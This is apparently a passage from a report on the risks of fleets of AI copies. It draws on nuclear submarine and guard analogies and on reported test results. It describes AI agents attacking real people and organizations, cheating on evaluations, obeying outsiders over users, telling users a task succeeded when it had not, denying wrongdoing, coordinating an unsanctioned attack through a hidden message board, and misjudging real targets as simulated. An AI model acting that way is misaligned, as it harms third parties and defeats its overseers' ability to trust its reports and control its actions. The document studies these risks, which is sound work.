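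| Survival | Obedience | R | U | Loss if harm saturates | Loss if harm grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Independent | Shared | 99.9% | 0.29% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Shared | Independent | 89.9% | 2.0% | 12% | 12% |
| Shared | Shared | 89.9% | 0.29% | 10% | 46% |

Independent survival is better in every comparison. Shared obedience is better only if the first unauthorized act does nearly all the harm. A designer who doesn't know how harm grows has good reason to prefer independence in both survival and obedience, because that choice loses 2.1% whichever harm rule applies.

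Identical copies tend to end up in the bottom row because they have the same weaknesses and so survive or fail together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes widespread reliance on a few models as a source of single points of failure, since a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that many instances of one model may share vulnerabilities, and concludes that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do.

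Copies of a model tend to obey or disobey together because the same weights give them the same aims and lead them to the same mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that, in ordinary tasks, when at least one of two instances of a model failed, both did 90% of the time.

Some failures don't affect every copy, even when the copies are identical. A bomb that destroys one data centre doesn't destroy another on a different continent, and a damaged chip affects only the copy that runs on it. Copies in different places also receive different sensor readings, so a faulty local sensor can mislead some without misleading all of them. Spreading the copies out therefore makes their chances of surviving a physical attack nearly independent, but it protects them much less from an exploit and does nothing about the aims they share.

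Using different models would help to the extent that they really differ. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture* notes that developers often train new models on the outputs of a few leading ones, and that this can pass on exploitable defects. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that as models become more capable, their errors become more alike. Two models with different names and owners may therefore still share much of their β.

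Both kinds of shared failure can also come from the same flaw. An opponent who could take control of one copy through an exploit could probably take control of them all, and then either silence the fleet before an attack or turn it on somebody else. The calculations above treat c and β as separate, but for copies with identical weights, a single discovery by an attacker could raise both.

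## How often do AI copies act without authorization, and do they do it together?

Nobody knows how often an AI copy would retaliate without permission, because no publicly known AI system has the power to retaliate by itself. The closest measurements come from tests of how often AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, go beyond what somebody asked or allowed them to do. Agents did this in anywhere from none to nearly half of the runs, and much of the variation comes from what the testers counted and how strongly they tempted the agent.

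### Rates in tests

In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had targeted real people and organizations during one of its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI had run seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to break into. The agents had live internet access, and the testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (8%). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

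The 19 actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs. If scattered at random, they would have occurred in about 18. Some of this clustering is because one model took nearly all the actions. An agent that has taken one such action may also be more likely to take another.

It isn't obvious whether these agents acted without authorization because of honest misjudgment or differing aims. OpenAI explains that AISI meant to authorize attacks only on the simulated networks, but that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) describes an agent that mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets, which looks like honest misjudgment. But the same agent invented identities and denied any wrongdoing when another user flagged its code, which looks much more like differing aims.

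AISI reported in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. By its definition, a model cheated if it pursued the goal of a task by doing something that the rules forbade or that lay outside the task's scope. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports AISI's results for two OpenAI models in a September 2026 comparison that used only simulated targets. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack on an out-of-scope target, without being asked, in 6.3% of runs. A pre-release version of the newer GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, did so in 29.2% of runs.

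OpenAI's own testing ranked the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, repeats OpenAI's statement that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also claims that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take actions such as unauthorized transactions in realistic browsing and office settings. Both sets of results could be correct, since a model may stay within limits in one kind of situation and exceed them in another. But a designer who saw only one of these tests could choose the worse model for the other situation.

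Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on more ordinary tasks, such as changing a password, in a sandbox of nine simulated apps. Each task had a plain version and versions that added hazards to the agent's surroundings, either one at a time or all together. In the authority hazard, someone other than the user sent a message that contradicted the user's instructions, for example by asking for a different password. The agent already had the information it needed to decline. Lia and Dipta counted a violation whenever the agent obeyed the other person over the user.

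| What the agent did | Plain task | That hazard alone | All hazards together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed somebody else over the user | 0% | 43.1% | 36.5% |
| Tried to change data in an app outside the task | 0.5% | 24.5% | 17.9% |
| Followed an instruction planted in a record | 0% | 11.1% | 10.1% |

(The zeros are automatic, because a plain task contains no such message or planted instruction. A fourth hazard, an ambiguous error, tested care more than obedience.)

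Some agents never opened the message, but 46.2% of those that read it in the version with every hazard complied. They complied about as often when the request involved money or credentials as when it involved something reversible, and the sender made little difference. In about half of the runs where an agent read the message, the agent acted on it and then told the user that the task had succeeded.

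The 0.5% figure may be the most interesting one for the fleet. It measures how often an agent goes into an app it shouldn't change without any invitation to do so. Adding one invitation raises that rate about fiftyfold.

### Why none of these rates is r

All these figures are rates per run, whereas r is a rate per year. To convert them, a designer needs to know how many opportunities a copy has each year to act without authorization. A copy with one opportunity a day and a 0.5% chance of misbehaving each time would have an 84% chance of acting without authorization at least once in a given year. Keeping r at 0.001 with daily opportunities would require a chance of about one in 365,000 each time.

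A retaliating copy would probably spend most of its time waiting, so serious occasions might be rare. If it met one a year and had a 0.5% chance of misbehaving each time, r would be 0.005, five times the value in the running example. With A equal to B, the best fleet would then shrink from 17 copies to 12. If each copy received one forged order a year and had a 43.1% chance of obeying it, r would be higher than s, and the best fleet would have no copies.

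These conversions show how sensitive the answer is, but they aren't forecasts. The agents in the tests were pursuing a goal, and breaking a rule often looked like a way to reach it. A copy on standby has no password to change or flag to capture. Its owner would presumably also train it for restraint and leave its safeguards on, whereas AISI removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. Testers also choose difficult situations to find failures, so their rates are higher than the average in ordinary service.

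The tests could also understate the danger, because designers can only include temptations they think of, and an opponent trying to trigger a retaliatory copy would look for others. An agent that handles reversible requests badly may be no better with irreversible ones, as Lia and Dipta's results on money and credentials illustrate. The measurements don't support any particular value of r, but they make it hard to assume a low one without evidence from the system itself.

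### Identical models make the same mistakes

It is easier to measure whether copies fail together on ordinary errors, because these happen often enough to compare. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 retail and financial missions in which one agent handed its work to another. An agent failed if it broke a fixed rule of the task, for instance by miscalculating a refund or leaving out a mandatory disclaimer. A program rather than an AI model checked the rules.

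In a third of the missions, both agents were instances of the same model, Mistral Small. The first agent failed on 39.4% of these missions and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Of the 2,418 missions where at least one agent failed, both failed on 2,177, which is the 90% mentioned earlier.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then replaced the second agent. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that one agent fails when the other fails, divided by the odds that it fails when the other succeeds. It would be 1 if the agents were independent.

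| Second agent | Both failed, when either did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 73.5% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 79.5% | 107 |

Using a different model reduced the association, but also switching vendors brought no consistent further reduction. The percentages seem to get worse in the last row because the replacement from the same vendor was a weaker model that failed on half of all missions, often alone. Those solitary failures lowered its percentage without making its mistakes any less related to its partner's.

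A handoff could produce joint failures by itself, since the second agent receives whatever the first one spoiled. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this by having agents work separately, without seeing each other's output, and the association remained strong. They also ran every model with little randomness, which probably made instances of the same model more alike.

In the beta-factor model, the figures for two identical agents correspond to a β of about 0.95, slightly above the 0.9 used earlier. For two models from different vendors, β would be about 0.88. If rogue acts followed the same pattern, and it extended from pairs to twenty copies, replacing identical copies with different models would raise U in the running example from 0.19% to 0.33% a year. The chance that all twenty go rogue together would fall only from 0.095% to 0.088%. A mixed fleet would therefore lose some of the benefit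 of copies obeying together and gain very little protection against a mass unauthorized act.

### Different programmers do too

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities had each written the same program, which decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Software engineers had hoped for independent failures in N-version programming, where several teams write a program from the same specification and a vote among the finished programs decides each output.

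Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

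The excess of joint failures over what independence would predict was far greater among programs that rarely failed. If the 13 Pascal programs had failed independently, they would have failed together on fewer than three inputs in a million. They did so on 419, about 155 times as many. Assuming independence can therefore produce a much larger error for rare failures than the factor of four found for common ones, and a designer would want rogue acts to be very rare.

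Most of the shared failures came from a mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages. A few rarer failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. A fleet built from several models would still need one set of rules for when to retaliate, and the models could all misapply a hard or ambiguous rule in the same way.

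Correlation limits how much redundancy helps, but redundancy still helps. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and used the majority's answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. About two-thirds of the groups had no failures.

### Shared mistakes and shared disobedience

These experiments measured competence. An agent that miscalculates a refund hasn't exceeded its authority, and agents that share blind spots in geometry could still differ in how they respond to a prohibition. The correlated errors are therefore evidence mainly about honest misjudgment and some kinds of malfunction, and only weak evidence about a copy that understands a rule and breaks it.

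AISI's results give indirect evidence on that question. One of the seven models took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in July, so the tendency to act without authorization seems to depend heavily on the model. The results also suggest that identical copies don't always act in unison. In the September comparison, Astra attacked in 29.2% of runs, although the weights were the same every time. The shared weights gave every run the same tendency to attack, and chance or small differences in circumstances decided whether it did.

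Suppose twenty copies faced the same situation, and each had a 29.2% chance of acting without permission. At least one would act 99.9% of the time, and about six would act on average. If defenders could contain five rogue copies but not six, as in the earlier example, they would be overwhelmed a little more than half the time. At Sol's rate of 6.3%, at least one of the twenty would still act 73% of the time, though usually only one or two would. A shared trigger can therefore make at least one unauthorized act likely even when most copies don't act.

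This calculation uses the same chance of an attack for every run. If some versions of the test nearly always led to an attack and others almost never did, copies in the same situation would make the same choice much more often than they would if every run had the average chance.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AI agents acting together without authorization happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' records, two from the evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

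OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. One agent started an unsanctioned message board. More than 50 others were using it within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by July 13. They posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. But Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined. Up to about 50 stayed out, though the count alone doesn't show whether they refused or were busy with something else. Some of those that joined may have taken part only briefly.

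Unlike independent failures, a shared cause or contagion can explain why 700 agents attacked the same company within days, and there is evidence for both.

About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single internal research model. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. Another agent had started a separate, much less active board about five hours before the main one. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up such boards since at least May. Some other agent would quite likely have started a board if the founder of the main one had not.

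The timing suggests that the attack spread from agent to agent. After one agent's method for the attack appeared on the board and another agent confirmed it, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments that agents gave each other and found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. The agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined because they thought the results would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may have contributed.

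Most plausibly, the shared cause made many agents ready to break the rules, and contact through the board led them to break the same rule at the same time. It is hard to say how much each mattered. Agents mostly found the board because they were already trying to cheat, so we can't infer from a rate of over 90% among them how many ordinary agents would have joined. The board also gave its users both a reason to attack and the means to do it, so an agent that never saw it might have stayed out only because it didn't know how to take part.

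The way the data were collected also makes the comparison harder. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts came from a search for agents that had been in contact with the board, which leaves out nearly all the agents that never found it. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Wu and colleagues ran an experiment in which they inserted forbidden actions into agents' histories. Their experiment is better evidence that exposure itself has an effect, because they chose which agents were exposed.

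Another company's model showed a smaller sign of the same behavior. iTnews reports that in AISI's July test, a Mythos 5 agent left account details where other agents in the same test could find them, and later added instructions for how the agents should coordinate.

The incident also shows that agents can be far more likely to join unauthorized activity than to start it. Of tens of thousands of agents, very few started a board, but more than nine in ten of those established on the main board joined the attack. Testing copies one at a time would measure only how often they start such activity.

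### What testing can prove

Even a perfect record leaves room for a dangerous r. Suppose a tester runs m independent trials and sees no unauthorized act. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^m. The highest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/m

If a tester sees no unauthorized actions in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 such trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

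Suppose an owner wants to keep the chance of any unauthorized act by 20 copies over ten years below 1%. The fleet would serve for 200 copy-years, so r has to be below about one in 20,000. By the rule of three, showing that r is this low requires about 60,000 copy-years without an incident.

| Copies | Clean copy-years for a ceiling of 10% over ten years | For 1% | For 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
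| 4 | 1,100 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| 20 | 5,700 | 60,000 | 600,000 |

With a 1% ceiling, each added copy requires about 3,000 more copy-years of testing without an incident. One incident would raise the requirement for 20 copies from 60,000 copy-years to about 95,000.

A fleet also has to be much safer than the ceiling to have a good chance of passing. If r were one in 20,000, the copies would have only a 5% chance of completing 60,000 copy-years without an incident. For a 90% chance, r would have to be about one in 570,000.

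Engineers met this problem in aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argued that no practical amount of testing can establish the very low failure rates such software needs. By the rule of three, establishing a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The fleet's requirement is comparable, since an r of one in 20,000 a year is about six failures in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli also concluded that using several separately written versions to make up for weak evidence about each one relies on the versions failing independently, which experiments can't establish at such low rates either.

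Testers can run AI agents more quickly and cheaply than aircraft, and can run many in parallel. Lia and Dipta's experiment included 202,290 runs, which would be more than three times the number needed if each run could stand for a copy-year of service. It is harder to make the trials resemble real service and keep them independent of each other.

Running 60,000 copies side by side for one year would provide enough trials, but they wouldn't be independent. If a shared cause arises once in a century, it has a 99% chance of not arising in the test year, and then all 60,000 copies will look safe. The test therefore counts as only one trial for such a cause. If no copy goes rogue, the test also can't be used to estimate β, because there are no cases to show whether copies go rogue together. This is why Bhardwaj and colleagues could measure correlation only for frequent failures. It is an assumption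 that their result also applies to rare unauthorized acts.

An owner who already has good reason to trust the copies needs less testing. Under the Beta belief described earlier, the average chance of an unauthorized act by 20 copies over ten years is about 10% before any testing, and around 1,800 clean copy-years bring it below 1%. But most of that reassurance comes from the starting belief, which gives even odds that r is below six in a million. Even with that belief, the owner would need about 11,500 clean copy-years to be 95% sure that r is below one in 20,000.

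Another way to reduce the burden is to look for near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, estimated for each test prompt how often the model would produce the unwanted behavior if given the same prompt many times. This probability can be measured even when it is tiny. The largest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, so a small test can forecast behavior in a much larger deployment. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviors including power-seeking choices and help with dangerous chemistry.

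If this held for a fleet, hundreds of trials might provide evidence that would otherwise require hundreds of thousands. But the method assumes that the test prompts are typical of later ones. A copy cut off by a real attack would be in a situation unlike anything in ordinary service, and a flaw that only appears there would leave no trend to extrapolate. The method also assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data, which was also the weak point of the false-alarm thresholds.

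A harder problem arises when a model can recognize a test. If copies recognized nine tests in ten and always behaved well in those, only a tenth of the trials would be informative, and the testing required would rise from 60,000 copy-years to 600,000. If they recognized every test, no number of trials would be enough.

Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 frequently reasons that the people it is attacking are simulated, and gives invalid reasons for thinking so. The targets in the original incident were real, and Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. This is evidence against the view that the model is harmless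 in the real world because it only misbehaves when it thinks nobody can get hurt. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A retaliating copy would have unusually good reason to suspect that an alarm was a test. If its owner ran ten realistic drills a year and real attacks came once in a hundred years, there would be about a thousand drills for each real attack. A copy that thinks firing in a drill is harmless could mistake a false alarm in service for another drill and fire for real. A copy that has learned that restraint is rewarded in drills could fail to answer a real attack, which would lower s. More realistic drills would give more informative results but also give a copy more reason to doubt that any alarm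 was real.

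## Did adding nuclear forces and guards work as the arithmetic predicts?

The formulas for R and U assume that adding a copy doesn't change how the others behave. That assumption can fail for people, because guards who know that colleagues are watching may watch less closely themselves, and managers who have hired more guards may take more risks. Nuclear sites and missile submarines provide the closest thing to a test of the arithmetic, though very little of the evidence is statistical.

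### How more guards could bring less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. His first reason was common-mode error, in which one component's failure makes all the others fail.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of the number of engines on an airliner. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. The formula for Pham's relays then applies to the aircraft, with an engine that stops quietly counted as failing open and one that explodes as failing closed. If each engine failed on one flight in ten (an unrealistically high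 rate that makes the differences visible), an aircraft with one engine would be lost on 10% of flights, one with two engines on 8.2% and one with three on 11.5%. Two engines are still best at realistic failure rates. According to Sagan, Boeing used this sort of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

An added guard can turn out to be an insider threat, much as an added engine can explode. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984. After a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists brought death threats, officials posted extra guards at her residence. Two Sikh bodyguards, one a long-serving favourite and the other newly added, then conspired to kill her. The crackdown had given both men the same motive, so an estimate that treated them as independent would have missed the risk.

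A loyal backup can also cause trouble. The American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland was an obvious first target, so the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby to check whether a sudden silence meant an attack or a broken link. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells Sagan's account of how the bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the backup itself might have produced a false sign of attack.

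Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, where people make less effort because they expect others to make up for it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the loss of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Reviews by more than 100 people missed its upside-down switches.

The third is overcompensation, which means using a safety improvement as a reason to take more risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, four senior managers at the booster manufacturer supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a backup seal, but the cold had weakened both seals. Similarly, the owner of an AI fleet could take a harder line in disputes because retaliation seemed assured, which might make an attack more likely.

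### Bunn's reply

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted that guards affect one another but doubted that the effect was as strong as Sagan's figures implied. Sagan's shirking model starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero at six guards. Bunn kept the same starting point but multiplied effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard in one version and by 0.95 in another. He also tried a model in which a lone guard is only 10% effective, each added guard up to the tenth raises everyone's effectiveness by a fifth, and each guard after that lowers it by 5%.

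The table applies the formula for R to these four assumptions, with a guard's effectiveness in place of s.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Rise, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

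Bunn thought multiplication more plausible than subtraction, because many sites have large guard forces and the people who run those sites evidently don't believe that six guards are worthless. That is fairly weak evidence, since Sagan had pointed out that officials also add guards to be seen doing something. Bunn's rising curve has a more specific basis. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they had enough colleagues with them.

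He also added to Sagan's list of ways expansion can go wrong. A site that expands in a hurry may overwork its existing guards, hold down their pay or skimp on background checks. Software doesn't get tired, but a fleet that spread quickly to new data centres would need people to run them, and vetting those people hastily could raise r.

Copies could also "shirk", though not out of laziness. As earlier calculations showed, a copy that knows others can act should demand stronger evidence, which lowers its s. Suppose s starts at 0.3 and falls by 5% of its value with each added copy. With A equal to B, the best fleet still has 17 copies, but the expected loss rises from 1.9% of B to 10.7%, and no fleet retaliates more than about 91% of the time. Deterring an opponent with G/D at 0.9 would take 14 copies instead of seven. If s fell by 15% with each copy, R would peak at 58% with six copies, and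 a defence other than redundancy would work better against that opponent.

Bunn also argued that a small force may have too few people to guard against insiders with a two-person rule, which requires at least two people to be present wherever one could cause a catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards, he notes, use a three-person rule. He added that a traitor matters less in a large force. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defence is in serious trouble, but if there are twenty guards, the remaining nineteen should still win.

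Bunn's argument about the traitor depends on the loyal guards being able to overpower the disloyal one together. It fails for copies that can each act alone. One rogue copy among twenty can do as much harm as one among five, because the loyal copies cannot call back its attack, and the larger fleet is almost four times as likely to contain one. The argument would apply to a fleet only if other copies could stop an unauthorized act before it did damage.

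Even pairs of people can fail together. Bunn and Sagan describe a robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004, in which the vault opened only if two managers cooperated. The thieves kidnapped members of both managers' families and took £26 million. (Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, and a court acquitted him.)

Sagan and Bunn did not base their curves on measurements. Bunn proposed collecting data from mock attacks on nuclear sites, though he noted that guards know these are tests and may shirk less than usual. Years later, Sagan said the exchange had made both men realize how little good empirical work existed on insider threats, according to CISAC (2017), a research centre at Stanford.

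### When supervision doesn't keep up

With so little data available, Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site whose managers hire guards whenever security seems too low. Insiders made the policy backfire. Shirking made it wasteful and worsened the insider problem. Overcompensation did no damage by itself, but it pushed the site into a state where insiders could easily do harm.

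An earlier conference version of the model shows that insiders mattered so much because hiring outpaced supervision. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers could supervise ten guards. Infiltrators made up 0.05% of a force that size, but 1% of a force a fifth larger. Security improved at first, then fell before it reached the target, and managers hired still more guards in response. Adding guards worked when supervision grew along with the force.

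Shirking had a milder effect because the model limited how far each guard's effectiveness could fall. With 20% more guards than normal, each was 70% as effective, so the whole force was only 84% as strong as before. With twice as many guards, each was 55% as effective, the model's minimum, so the force was 10% stronger. A subtractive model like Sagan's would have given a much worse result. The simulation therefore supports his hypotheses only by showing that they work as he described under these assumed curves.

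It does identify a drawback that the formula for U leaves out. If r behaved like infiltration in this model, increasing the number of copies from 10 to 12 without adding supervision would raise r from 0.001 to 0.02 and U from 1.0% to 21.5%. The people and tools that check copies may be expensive even though the copies are cheap, so oversight could limit the size of a fleet long before hardware does.

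Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, asked when a military planner should pay for duplication. They classify forces by whether the units are identical and whether the planner needs the output of every unit or only the best one. The hypothetical fleet has identical units and needs only one to succeed, which they call true redundancy. The American combination of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles is "mission overlap", because its parts do the same job by different means.

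In their simplest case, each unit costs C and independently succeeds with probability p, and success is worth V. A second unit pays if:

p(1 − p)V > C

This has the same form as the rule for adding a second copy to the fleet, with A in place of V and the added rogue risk in place of C. Blanken and Lepore show that a second unit is worth more if it tends to succeed when the first fails. They say that perfect negative correlation makes success certain, but that is true only if each unit works at least half the time. In the running example, each copy works with probability 0.3, so the chance that at least one of two copies works is at most 60%.

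They also describe armies that used duplication to control disloyalty. The early Soviet army placed political commissars beside its commanders, and an order was valid only if a commissar had countersigned it. The commissars made unauthorized orders less likely because they could block an order but couldn't give one alone, though they also weakened the officers' authority and freedom of action. Adding more commanders instead would have made unauthorized orders more likely.

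### Submarines that can launch without the capital

Missile submarines resemble the fleet more closely than guards do, because each one may have to act after losing contact with its government. Britain has kept at least one on patrol at all times since April 1969. It has four, of which typically one is on patrol, one is in long-term maintenance, and the other two are training, undergoing shorter repairs or preparing to take over. The government kept the number at four in its 2015 defence review, saying it needed that many to be sure of having one at sea.

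The repair schedule matters as much as the number of boats. If each boat were independently ready half the time, at least one of four would be ready only 94% of the time. The Navy does better by scheduling repairs so that they don't coincide. This dependence helps because when one boat is away, another is more likely to be ready.

Britain therefore has four boats but usually relies on one to retaliate. It tries to keep s high by hiding that boat, and accepts a low N. If each boat at sea has an s of 0.95 and an r of 0.001, and A is a hundredth of B, the best number at sea against a fixed threat is one. With an s of 0.3, the best number is four, but R is lower (76% instead of 95%) and U is higher (0.4% instead of 0.1%).

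Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. A commander opens this "letter of last resort" only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and left nobody with authority to give orders. The contents are secret, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The historian Peter Hennessy has described the likely choices as retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, or placing the submarine under an ally's command.

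The letter delegates authority only after decapitation, but the crew can physically launch at any time because British submarines need no code from London to fire. A launch does require several people on board to cooperate, including the commander and the officer who pulls the trigger. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Navy had resisted proposals for coded locks in the 1960s, objecting to the suggestion that senior officers might disobey clear orders.

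American missile submarines worked in a similar way from their first patrol in 1960 until 1997. Other American nuclear weapons got coded locks during this period, but the Navy argued that a submerged boat might be unable to receive a code after an attack, and that nobody was likely to capture a submarine at sea. Instead, Navy procedure required officers to check a launch order against sealed codes on board, and required the captain, the executive officer and several others to take part in firing. The codes proved that an order was genuine, but they didn't physically prevent a crew from firing without one.

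Near the end of the Cold War, a commission under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick reviewed these safeguards and recommended a lock that needed outside information to open. The Pentagon's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review ordered such locks for the Trident submarines by 1997. A sudden attack on Washington had become less likely, which lowered A in the model and made the old rogue risk harder to justify.

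### What an empty record proves

No one is publicly known to have launched a nuclear weapon without authority. The world's stockpiles have averaged very roughly 30,000 warheads since 1945, with a peak above 60,000 in the 1980s and about 12,000 today, for a total of about 2.4 million warhead-years. By the rule of three, the yearly rate per warhead is below about one in 800,000, a bound 800 times lower than the running example's r.

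This would be strong evidence if every warhead were a separate trial. But a submarine crew controls many warheads, and all the crews in a navy share training, codes and procedures, so the limit depends on what counts as an independent trial.

| One independent unit | Exposure since 1945 | 95% upper limit on the yearly rate per unit |
|---|---|---|
| A warhead | 2.4 million years | 1 in 800,000 |
| A crew controlling 20 warheads | 120,000 years | 1 in 40,000 |
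| A country's command system | about 500 years | 0.6% |
| The whole world | 81 years | 3.7% |

(These are rough figures. Many warheads were in storage, and twenty per crew is only an illustration.)

The first and last rows describe the same clean record, so multiplying the limit for one warhead by 30,000 warheads gives about 3.7% a year again. Dividing the world's risk among more warheads makes r look smaller without making the world safer. The smaller figure is also misleading when applied to a small fleet. If it applied to AI copies, twenty of them would have a U of at most 0.0025% a year. But if the danger came entirely from causes that affect a whole arsenal at once, the lowest limit the record could support would be 3.7%, about 1,500 times higher.

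The 37 years in which American submarines sailed without outside codes have the same weakness. For a flaw common to every crew, the many hundreds of boat-years amount to only 37 years of evidence, which rules out only a yearly failure rate above about 8%. Those years are also weak evidence about the present arrangement, because the procedures have changed.

A crisis is one such common cause. *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) describes how American destroyers forced three Soviet submarines to the surface during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, not knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. According to one crew member, a captain who thought war might have begun ordered his nuclear torpedo armed before others talked him down. At about the same time, American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off from Alaska to protect a lost spy plane.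 Hellman quotes Sagan as saying that the only remaining control on those weapons was the pilots' discipline. The same confrontation put crews on both sides under strain, so their restraint doesn't count as several independent successes.

The record could also be clean partly because nobody would be here to calculate the frequency of unauthorized launches if one had led to a war that destroyed civilization. This explanation applies less to a single launch that did limited damage, since plenty of people would have survived to report it. Sagan concluded, as Milan transcribes him, that the American commands had less success than people knew but more than anyone should reasonably have expected.

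### Estimating a catastrophe that hasn't happened

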